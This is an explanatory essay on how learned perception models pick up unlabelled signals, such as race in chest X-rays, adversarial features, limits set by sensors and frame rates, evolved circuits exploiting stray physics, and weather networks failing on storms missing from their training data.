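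So the signal is spread across the image and across coarse and fine detail. But these experiments could only rule out explanations that somebody had thought of, and Gichoya and colleagues accepted that a combination of features might account for part of the result.

Their paper describes the task as beyond human experts but doesn't report a formal test of them in its main results. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues asked three board-certified radiologists to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from each group. The radiologists did fairly well on sex and worse on age, but their guesses about race were barely better than chance. The researchers compared them with CheXzero, a network that had learned from X-rays paired with written reports. With a new final layer trained on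 its features, CheXzero scored 0.78 for identifying Black patients and 0.92 for identifying women. The comparison favours the network, since that final layer learned from labelled examples and radiologists rarely practise the task, but it does show that experts don't already use the signal.

### Tracing the signal

Later work has narrowed down the source but not settled it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe a 2023 study in which Burns and colleagues identified race from the histogram of grey levels alone. The histogram records how many pixels have each brightness, but not where they are. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in average brightness levels for different tissues. The two results are compatible because two sets of images can have the same average brightness but differently shaped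 histograms.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 study by W. Lotter, which found that technical settings such as the view (how the patient is positioned relative to the X-ray beam) contribute heavily to race recognition. According to its title, correcting for these settings also reduces underdiagnosis bias. Staff often use portable machines, which give a different view, for patients too ill to stand. If one group gets portable scans more often, the view predicts race even if nothing in the patients' bodies does.

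This weakens an argument that Gichoya and colleagues made in the 2022 paper. They reasoned that patients in two of their datasets had been scanned in the same places by the same processes, presumably regardless of race, and that networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race. But staff using one machine in one hospital can take different views of different patients. Lotter's finding resembles the invisible traces of camera settings that Stojnić and colleagues found in image networks. In both cases, part of the signal comes from how somebody took the picture.

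Sutariya and Petersen tested how much of the signal for race lies outside the lungs. They trained networks to detect disease on X-rays from one hospital, then measured how well a new final layer could predict race from the networks' features. On another hospital's X-rays, the AUC for race was 0.623 with whole images and 0.593 with images cropped to a box around the lungs. Masking everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.566, but also cut the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696, whereas cropping left diagnosis almost unchanged. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so cropping removed about a quarter of the usable signal for race and masking removed nearly half. On X-rays from the original hospital, neither cropping nor masking made much difference.

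In a second example, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs* (2018), Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye to predict age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and major cardiac events. Clinicians are not trained to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, and the original result did not show what the networks were responding to.

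*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023), from another Google team, describes a way to investigate this. The team first trained a classifier, for example to tell male from female retinas. They then trained an image generator to reproduce each photograph while preserving the classifier's prediction. They changed the generator's internal settings one at a time and selected those that most often changed the prediction by more than a set amount. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at pairs of images that differed only in one of these settings and proposed what it represented.

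The panel found differences between male and female retinas that the medical literature had not described and that seemed physiologically plausible. It also found signals with little to do with disease. A classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye responded to eye make-up, and one that detected abnormal chest X-rays responded to underexposure. Lang and colleagues presented all of these as hypotheses because their method can show that a classifier reacts to a change in the image, but not why that change correlates with the condition.

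### Patterns too faint for people to see

The networks in these studies sometimes relied on things a person could see once somebody pointed them out, like make-up. Research on adversarial examples suggests that networks also use patterns people can't see at all. An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies because of a change too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these changes often exploit real regularities in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded the failures as defects in the networks.

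Their definition covers a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, and it is useful if it correlates with the right answer, so that E[y f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to every image:

E[min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. For instance, if y f(x) averages 0.1 and an invisible change can always lower it by 0.2, the worst-case average is −0.1. Ordinary training does not include the worst-case test. When the weights start at zero, the gradient for the weight on f is proportional to E[y f(x)], so training puts weight on an invisible feature just as it does on a visible one.

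To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a trained network put them in a different class, and then relabelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures, and it scored well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they picked the new classes at random, only the invisible changes connected the pictures to their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

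Li, Wang and colleagues disputed how much this proves in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). The original experiments used supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful in self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by tasks such as filling in hidden patches, while robust features held up better. They concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts than to general facts about what images show.

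These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. The relabelling experiment is good evidence that labelled training finds patterns that nobody specified or can see. The objection is a reason not to expect another training method to find the same patterns, or to assume that they correspond to anything outside the dataset. End-to-end learning can fill the gaps in a designer's hand-written list only if the patterns it finds do correspond to something outside the dataset.

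### The labels came from people

In the main experiments on race and retinas, the researchers supplied the categories. They trained networks on thousands of images labelled "Black", "White" or "Asian", or "male" or "female", and the networks learned to predict those labels from signals in the images that nobody had known about.

The gradient formula contains the target y, so a pattern gains weight only if it helps predict something a person chose as the target. Finding a channel means learning a function of the input that predicts a category somebody has already defined, whereas forming a category means developing an internal feature that stands for a property nobody supplied. If no label or other training signal distinguished loose wheels from other things, a perception system would need to form a category to represent a loose wheel.

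One way to test whether a network learns race without being trained to is to train it on another task and check whether its features predict race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the 2022 study, includes such a test. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze its weights, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the frozen features. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. It was 0.83 when they used a network trained to recognise individual patients. They concluded that networks probably learn cues to race and use them in their decisions even when nobody trains them to.

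Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that the test can't support this conclusion. Suppose a network has two internal features, a and b, and predicts an object's colour from a + b. A new final layer could read the object's shape from a − b, even though the colour prediction ignores that difference. To show that this happens in practice, they ran the race test on networks with very different histories:

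| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network that had never seen an X-ray was as good at predicting race from X-rays as one trained to find disease in them. Even random weights preserved much of the signal, because scrambling an image doesn't necessarily destroy its information. The new final layer learned the category from race labels. Yang and colleagues' figure of 0.78 for CheXzero comes from the same kind of test on different data, so it is also weak evidence that the network had formed a category of its own.

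Glocker and colleagues also examined the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a network's features vary most and needs no race labels. They then checked whether racial groups lay in different places along those directions. In the disease network they saw no obvious separation by race or sex, though statistical tests suggested some association between race and the predictions. When they trained a network on race, sex and disease together, the groups separated clearly and race was much easier to predict from the features than in the disease network, so the training labels evidently had a large effect on how the network organised its features.

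Broader training may reduce that dependence. In a follow-up, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined a foundation model, a large network that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. It had learned from more than 800,000 chest X-rays, and nobody had trained it on sex or race. In the three directions most closely tied to disease, ten of twelve comparisons between groups by sex or race showed significant differences, compared with four of twelve in an ordinary disease network. But a difference between two groups' average positions does not show that the model has a feature representing group membership, because any property that differs between the groups, such as build, could produce it.

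### Whether a network uses what it carries

A category matters to perception only if it affects the output. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for 24 patient characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six networks. For each characteristic, they fitted a linear model to predict the network's features from it, subtracted the prediction from the features, and retrained the final layer to detect the finding. If information about race, for example, helped the network detect a finding, removing it should reduce accuracy.

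| Characteristic | How well a new layer could read it (AUC) | Average drop in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 characteristics to read but made almost no difference, while heart failure was harder to read and mattered most. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding among the patients best predicted how much it mattered, and alone explained about half of the variation. This roughly matches the covariance formula, since a signal unrelated to the target gains no lasting weight.

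The method removes only linear traces. A small nonlinear network could still predict race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91, so the tiny drop for race does not rule out that some model uses it. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method and got the same ranking, with heart failure and age at the top and sex and race at the bottom.

EMJ's *AI Model Bias in Diagnostic Medical Imaging* reports on a 2024 study in which the models that predicted race most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, which would make sense if they were using race as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues, however, found that models that lost more accuracy when race was removed did not tend to have larger accuracy gaps between racial groups. Those gaps averaged 0.069, dozens of times larger than the effect of removing race, and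 seemed to follow how common each finding was in each group. A correlation across models can't establish whether reading race leads a model to misdiagnose, or whether something else, such as the mix of patients, produces both the accurate race predictions and the diagnostic gaps.

### Features that nobody labelled

Eye make-up in Lang and colleagues' study is a better candidate for a category that training formed without anyone specifying it. The classifier was trained to detect low haemoglobin, and the researchers found afterwards that changing the make-up in the images changed the classifier's output. This shows that the classifier used the signal, and no one had to train a new layer to detect it. But the classifier may not separate make-up from the rest of the picture as the image generator did. It might respond to any dark line near the lashes, in which case "make-up" is the panel's category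 rather than the classifier's.

In astronomy, volunteers for the Galaxy Zoo project classify galaxies by following a fixed decision tree of questions about their shape. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) studied two networks that process galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. One, Zoobot, learned from human labels, while the other learned without labels by reconstructing images.

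To find out what such networks represent, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. If a is the activity for one image, the autoencoder looks for

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ,

where the d's are fixed patterns of activity and most of the z's are zero for any given image. Researchers can then collect the images that most strongly activate one pattern and see what they have in common. Neither step requires a label for the property they hope to find.

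Principal component analysis of the labelled network mostly recovered distinctions already in the Galaxy Zoo questions. The sparse autoencoders matched those questions more closely and also found interpretable features that the questions don't cover. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that learning can find signals nobody specified, because patterns in the network's activity tracked properties missing from the list people wrote. Wu and Walmsley call the features candidates and acknowledge that interpreting them remains difficult. An autoencoder always produces some patterns, and a person has to look through the matching images to decide which are meaningful. The existence of a pattern also doesn't show whether the network's answers depend on it.

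There is strong evidence that training finds signals nobody anticipated, with results from several kinds of image and tests on data from other hospitals, but the evidence that it forms new categories is suggestive at best. Researchers could test whether it forms new categories more directly by removing one question from the Galaxy Zoo tree, training several networks on the remaining answers, and looking for a single feature that tracks the missing property in all of them. They would then need to change that feature and check whether the networks' predictions changed too. They should include a network with random weights as a control, since Glocker and colleagues found that such a network can pass an easier test.

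## How sensors and input formats limit both kinds of model

A network with random weights preserved much of the signal for race because the X-rays already contained it. No training could have supplied that signal if the X-rays had lacked it. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, defines this limit exactly, and the limit applies to both hand-designed and learned models.

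### Processing cannot add information

Let S be a fact about the world, X a model's input, and Z anything the model computes from X, such as a feature or a label. The mutual information between S and X is

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S beforehand, in bits, and H(S|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. If a door is equally likely to be shut or open, H(S) is 1 bit. The data processing inequality is

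I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

To prove it, we can split the information that X and Z jointly carry about S in two ways:

I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z).

The second term on the left, I(S;Z|X), is the information Z adds about S when X is already known. It is zero because Z depends on the world only through X. The last term on the right, I(S;X|Z), can't be negative, so I(S;Z) can't be greater than I(S;X).

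Suppose the glass door described earlier reflects one laser pulse in ten back to the robot when it is shut, and none when it is open. An echo proves that the door is shut. If there is no echo, the probability that it is shut falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent. On average, one pulse carries about 0.05 bits about the door. If an engineer then adds a filter that deletes isolated echoes as noise, the filtered data look the same whether the door is shut or open, so they carry 0 bits about it.

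X must include everything the model receives, such as a map, earlier readings or the time of day. The inequality ignores how hard the information is to extract. Processing is still useful because it can turn a faint pattern into one the next stage can detect.

### What a camera misses between frames

A camera that takes 30 frames a second records a lamp's brightness at times n/30, where n is the number of the frame. If the lamp flickers at f cycles a second, its brightness in frame n varies as cos(2πfn/30). Subtracting whole turns from the angle doesn't change a cosine, so at 50 Hz

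cos(2π × 50n/30) = cos(2π × 50n/30 − 2π × 2n) = cos(2π × 10n/30).

A camera recording 30 frames per second can produce identical frames from lamps flickering at 10, 20, 40, 50, 70 and 80 Hz, so they all seem to flicker at 10 Hz. This effect is called aliasing. The apparent frequency is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest multiple of the frame rate. A 60 Hz lamp seems constant because it completes exactly two cycles between frames, so every frame records it at the same brightness. To avoid aliasing, the frame rate must be more than twice the highest frequency in the signal.

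Aliasing can hide which lamp of a traffic light is lit. Suppose an LED traffic light pulses 60 times a second and is on for a quarter of each cycle, while a camera takes 30 frames a second and exposes each for one millisecond. If the first exposure falls in the dark part of the cycle, so do all the others, and every lamp looks unlit. No model could tell from these images whether the light was red or green. An exposure of 13 milliseconds would always catch some light, because the lamp is never dark for longer than 12.5 milliseconds.

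### What a camera records without anyone intending it

Designers can also underestimate how much information a sensor captures. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) recovered sound from silent video of ordinary objects, such as a crisp packet. Sound makes the packet's surface vibrate, usually by far less than the width of a pixel, and each movement slightly changes the brightness of pixels along the edges in the image. The change in any one pixel is too small to distinguish from noise, but averaging over N pixels with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √N, or 100 for ten thousand pixels.

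The researchers mostly used high-speed cameras, since speech contains frequencies of hundreds or thousands of hertz. They also recovered some sound at frequencies above the frame rate of an ordinary camera. Many ordinary cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the rows of the image one after another, so a single frame contains many slightly different moments. A description of the camera that gives only its frame rate omits this. A rolling shutter can also reveal the 60 Hz flicker that seemed constant above, as light and dark bands across the lamplit scene.

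This supports the view that raw data contain more than designers expect, but finding the extra information didn't require learning in this case. Davis and colleagues worked out the side channel from the physics of vibrating objects and wrote the signal processing by hand.

### People also choose the input format

A signal that the sensor captures may still be lost before it reaches the model. Engineers often shrink images to save computation, for example from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 224 × 224. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 15 wide then becomes about 8 pixels tall and 2 wide. Shrinking removes some signals sooner than others. Race was still detectable in X-rays of 4 × 4 pixels, but a thin chain across a car park entrance would disappear at a much higher resolution.

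Many current networks also cut the image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a list of numbers. A colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. A list of at least 768 numbers can preserve all the information in the patch, but a linear conversion to only 256 numbers loses at least 512 of the 768 independent ways a patch can vary. People set the patch size and the length of the list, and training then determines which variations are lost.

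For video, engineers usually save the most computation by dropping frames. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash at about one frame a second and Qwen3-VL-235B at two. An event lasting a fifth of a second has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a frame at one frame a second and a 40 per cent chance at two.

For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions whose answers depend on brief events, and rejected questions that people could answer without seeing the crucial moment. In a sample of 300 videos, 88 per cent of the events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models answered 39.6 per cent correctly, and most of the open-source models scored below 25 per cent. More frames helped some models. But when people checked a subset of the errors, they found cases where the frames already contained enough evidence to answer, so missing input explains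 only part of the failure.

Other evidence on frame rates is mixed. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) covers harnesses, software wrapped around a model to help it work through a video. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 12.1 percentage points from a harness on questions labelled as needing 8 frames a second, and 18.9 on those labelled as needing 24. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash also gained more on the second group, but Qwen 3.8 Flash gained about the same on both. These labels describe the questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling more frames. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) found that varying the frame rate barely changed how much eight models relied on the video for 100 questions about temporal reasoning. In a further test of five models, reliance stayed flat between 8 and 24 frames a second. Liu and colleagues may have seen improvements because of the questions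 they chose, since extra frames can't help much if a model can answer from the general scene.

### Shapes that only motion reveals

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more extreme test, SpookyBench, in which every frame looks like random noise. In most of the 451 videos, the noise inside a shape drifts one way and the noise outside it drifts the other. People group the specks that move together and see a word or an object, but it vanishes when the video pauses. In 57 videos, the shapes come from filmed scenes, and one part of the noise moves while the rest stays still.

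Six people identified about 98 per cent of the videos correctly, while all 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. The researchers also tested three people and four models on 120 of the videos at lower frame rates.

| Frames per second | Human accuracy | Accuracy of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% |

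Frame sampling therefore can't be the whole explanation. People fail at one frame a second, but the information may still be there, because the noise patterns only shift. Software that compared frames over larger distances could in principle work out which regions had shifted together.

Upadhyay and colleagues then trained two of the models on 400 SpookyBench videos, and both still scored zero on the rest. They concluded that the networks' architecture prevents them from extracting shape from motion alone. But 400 videos is a small training set for learning a new kind of feature, so the result is better evidence that existing models are hard to adapt than that no network could learn the task.

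The researchers then ran a classical optical-flow algorithm, a hand-designed method that estimates how each part of an image moves between frames. They drew the boundaries of the moving regions onto the noise and gave the models the marked frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0 to 59 per cent and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 52 per cent, though both stayed below 4 per cent on the filmed scenes. By the data processing inequality, the boundaries can't contain any information about the shapes that the original video lacked. If the algorithm used frames that the models' own sampling would have dropped, part of the improvement came from restoring lost input. But the models also failed at 30 frames a second, which suggests that they were missing a category as well, because they had no usable feature for "a region that moves together" even though they had words for the shapes.

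This weakness also appears in models that do not answer in words. *GenMatter* (2026) compares human judgements of which moving dots belong to the same object with those of FlowSAM, a learned segmentation model that relies on motion cues. FlowSAM's output accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in the human judgements.

Newer language models have done little better on a similar test. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 puzzles made from moving dots and intended to keep automated programs off websites. Each puzzle is a three-second video with six possible answers, showing text, a rotating object or a person's movements. Models that operated a web browser, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged between 13.8 and 16.8 per cent. Guessing would give 16.7 per cent, and people scored 99.6. When the researchers removed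 the moving background, the models' scores rose to between 40 and 68 per cent, so most of the difficulty came from separating the shape from its surroundings.

These models worked from screenshots and may have received too few frames, so Zhang and colleagues also gave them 10 frames a second directly, without the browser. They scored between 17.0 and 20.9 per cent. Scores from guessing on 600 questions typically vary by about 1.5 points, so the best model may have picked up a little of the signal. The human score probably overstates the gap between people and models, because people saw the full 30 frames a second, and people on SpookyBench scored only 59 per cent at 10 frames a second. The models' developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. A model that is allowed to run code could also pass by applying an optical-flow algorithm to the video, without any change in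 its own perception.

### Why learning cannot create new observables

Cariani (1998) argued that when a learning machine has fixed sensors, those sensors determine its observables, the properties of the world that it can measure. Learning adjusts how the machine maps those observables to decisions. If the designers left out an observable that the task needs, the machine cannot replace it by computing on the others. A person has to notice the problem and add the missing observable.

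This is close to the data processing inequality, but Cariani's illustration of it doesn't distinguish features a model can compute from its existing inputs from features that require a new measurement. He shows letters A and B scattered across a plot of two features so that no straight line separates them, then adds a third feature that makes them easy to separate. A model can sometimes compute such a feature itself. For example, if the right answer y is 1 when two binary inputs x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match, no straight line separates the cases. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature makes them linearly separable, since y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The product adds no information, and a network can learn to compute it. But if y depends on a third quantity that no sensor measures, the network can't compute the missing feature from x₁ and x₂.

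Cariani described four ways for a machine to gain new observables. It can put an instrument in front of an existing sensor, just as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks that people can hear. It can act on the world and measure what happens, so a robot could push the glass door to find out whether it is shut. It can build a new sensor. Finally, it can take in a rich physical copy of its surroundings and form internal detectors as it needs them. End-to-end learning on raw data resembles this last method, so Cariani's argument also supports giving models inputs that people have processed as little as possible.

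His example of a machine that built its own sensor was a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and supplied a limited electric current. Iron threads grew between electrodes where the most current flowed, and dissolved into the acidic solution where the current stopped. Pask could reward the device with extra current, which let more threads grow, without specifying their shape. Vibrations, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution also affected the threads.

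Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Pask trained one of his electrochemical devices as an ear. After about half a day, it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although nobody had given it a microphone. He grew other devices that detected magnetism or differences in acidity. The ear developed its own way of detecting sound, but a person still decided which distinction to reward.

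### Circuits that used the physics around them

Pask could grow an ear because he left the physical medium open to influences he hadn't listed. Two later experiments at the University of Sussex did the same with electronics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first, in which Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a 100-cell corner of a reconfigurable chip, where each cell normally performs a simple logical operation. The circuit had no clock or external timing components. Many people thought the task was impossible, because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond.

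Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. He loaded every string onto the real chip, fed it both tones, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the rest by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with higher scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

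To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many of the 100 as he could at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour, and found that it needed only 32. Some of those 32 had no connecting path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values, and fixing one of them severely impaired it. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital circuit designers deliberately ignore such effects to keep their description of how the parts interact simple. The evolutionary search could use them because it scored circuits only on their output voltage.

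The circuit also came to depend on its surroundings. During evolution, the chip's temperature was about 31°C, give or take 5°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit had to measure time using delays and other electrical properties that change with temperature. Its score also fell by about 7 per cent when he moved it to another part of the same chip, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

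Layzell ran the second experiment, which he and Bird later analysed. He wanted to evolve a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz, using ten transistors but none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. In early trials he rewarded only the right frequency and strength, which failed because transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance. He therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Half of the 20 runs produced a circuit that oscillated within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

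Some other circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open electronic switch supplied the very high resistance needed to pick up such weak signals. Nobody had included a radio receiver in the design or radio waves in the task. The circuits had a new input channel, but it served as a shortcut, because the fitness score could not distinguish amplifying an outside signal from generating one.

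Bird and Layzell argued that no simulation could, in practice, have produced this result. A programmer has to specify how each outside influence changes a simulated sensor, and will include only influences that seem relevant. Simulated evolution can then select only among those influences. Layzell's circuits could evolve to use others because they operated in the physical world and their parts had no fixed roles and responded to many kinds of influence.

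This argument is convincing as a practical point. In principle, a detailed enough simulation of the laboratory's electromagnetic fields could include the computers' radio signals, and evolution could exploit them without anyone planning it. But a programmer would first have to put the computers in the simulated room. When the researchers simulated one of the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuit still failed to oscillate.

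Recorded data fall between these two cases. A camera can record signals that nobody specified, like the vibrations of the crisp packet, whereas images from a driving simulator contain only what its programs draw. Unlike Layzell's circuits, however, a network trained on a recording can use only what the original sensors captured.

Both experiments show that an automatic search can find channels that designers left out, as supporters of learning claim. They also support the opposing view, because the search did not select for channels that would still work elsewhere. One of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only with an oscilloscope connected, because it used the oscilloscope as a path to ground. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 per cent.

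Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a more general solution would score well. The circuits would then depend less on the conditions that people had thought to vary. But some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, which a designer would probably not have thought to vary.

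## What a model cannot learn from data that lacks it

If the soldering iron stayed connected throughout Layzell's experiment, no test could have penalised a circuit for relying on it. Training on recorded data has the same weakness, because it corrects a model only where some example exposes an error. A model with two inputs can illustrate what happens where no example does.

### Two inputs and a gap in the data

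Suppose a car's software chooses between braking (y = +1) and driving on (y = −1). It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability of braking, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The usual loss for such a classifier is the average of log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), and its gradient for each weight is

∂L/∂wⱼ = −E[y xⱼ σ(−ys)].

The factor σ(−ys) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, so examples it already gets right have little effect on the weights.

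Let x₁ be +1 when the lidar detects an obstacle and −1 when it detects none. Let x₂ be the output of a camera filter that responds to chains. If no road in the training data had a chain across it, x₂ was 0 in every example. Training then never changes w₂, the weight on x₂, so it keeps its random initial value.

Suppose training stops when w₁ reaches 3, and the car then meets a chain that the lidar misses, so that x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. If w₂ started at 0.2, the score is −2.8 and the probability of braking is 6 per cent. If w₂ started at −0.2, the probability is 4 per cent. In both cases the car will almost certainly hit the chain. When the filter responds more strongly, the car's behaviour depends on the arbitrary starting value of w₂. With x₂ = 20, the model that started at 0.2 brakes with a probability of 73 per cent, and the one that started at −0.2 with a probability of 0.1 per cent, although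 the two gave identical answers throughout training. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero and so removes the arbitrary value, but the resulting model ignores chains.

A different problem arises when both inputs vary, but always together. Let x₁ again stand for an obstacle, and let x₂ be +1 when the cars ahead have their brake lights on and −1 when they don't. If the two inputs agree in every training example, their weights have the same gradient and change by the same amount at each step. Training therefore changes only the sum w₁ + w₂, and the difference between the weights keeps its initial value. In all four models below, the weights sum to 3 and the loss on the training data is the same.

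| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Probability of braking: obstacle and brake lights | Probability of braking: obstacle, no brake lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| Trained from 0.4 and −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 95% | 65% |
| Uses only the obstacle | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Uses only the brake lights | 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

A few counterexamples help less than one might hope. Suppose the inputs disagree in 1 per cent of the training data, and the obstacle always gives the right answer. Write u for w₁ + w₂ and v for w₁ − w₂. If both weights start at zero and training takes small steps, u learns only from the common cases and v only from the rare ones:

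du/dt = 2 × 0.99 × σ(−u) and dv/dt = 2 × 0.01 × σ(−v).

When u reaches 3, v is only about 0.11, and the model brakes for an obstacle without brake lights with a probability of 53 per cent. v would need 99 times as much training as u to reach 3. If the inputs disagree in 10 per cent of the data, the probability of braking is 72 per cent when u reaches 3, and v needs nine times as much training as u.

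Thompson's circuit had a gap of this kind, since it worked poorly outside the temperatures at which it had evolved. But the two-input model is a pessimistic example, because it cannot apply what it learned about one input to the other. A deep network might learn from common cases a general relation that also holds in cases missing from its training data. Researchers can test this by removing one kind of event from the training data and measuring how well the network performs on it.

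### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on weather forecasts in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The experiment used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in to forecast further. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

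The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. To remove cyclones of roughly Category 3 and above, they deleted every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data. To check that the smaller dataset was not itself the problem, they made a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by deleting only samples without strong cyclones. Two further sets each left out the strong storms of a single ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5.

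| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but with storms somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the Western Pacific only | For that basin, much better than with worldwide removal |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | For that basin, much better than with worldwide removal |

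Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in a day in 2023. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on strong cyclones predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had the storm weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, without its pressure dropping below 980 hPa in five days. An emergency planner relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

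The networks had the input channels they needed to represent stronger storms. When the researchers started forecasts after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the input showed a stronger tropical cyclone than any in the reduced training data, but the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths they had learned.

The problem did not show up in ordinary scores. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and cyclone paths. Those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

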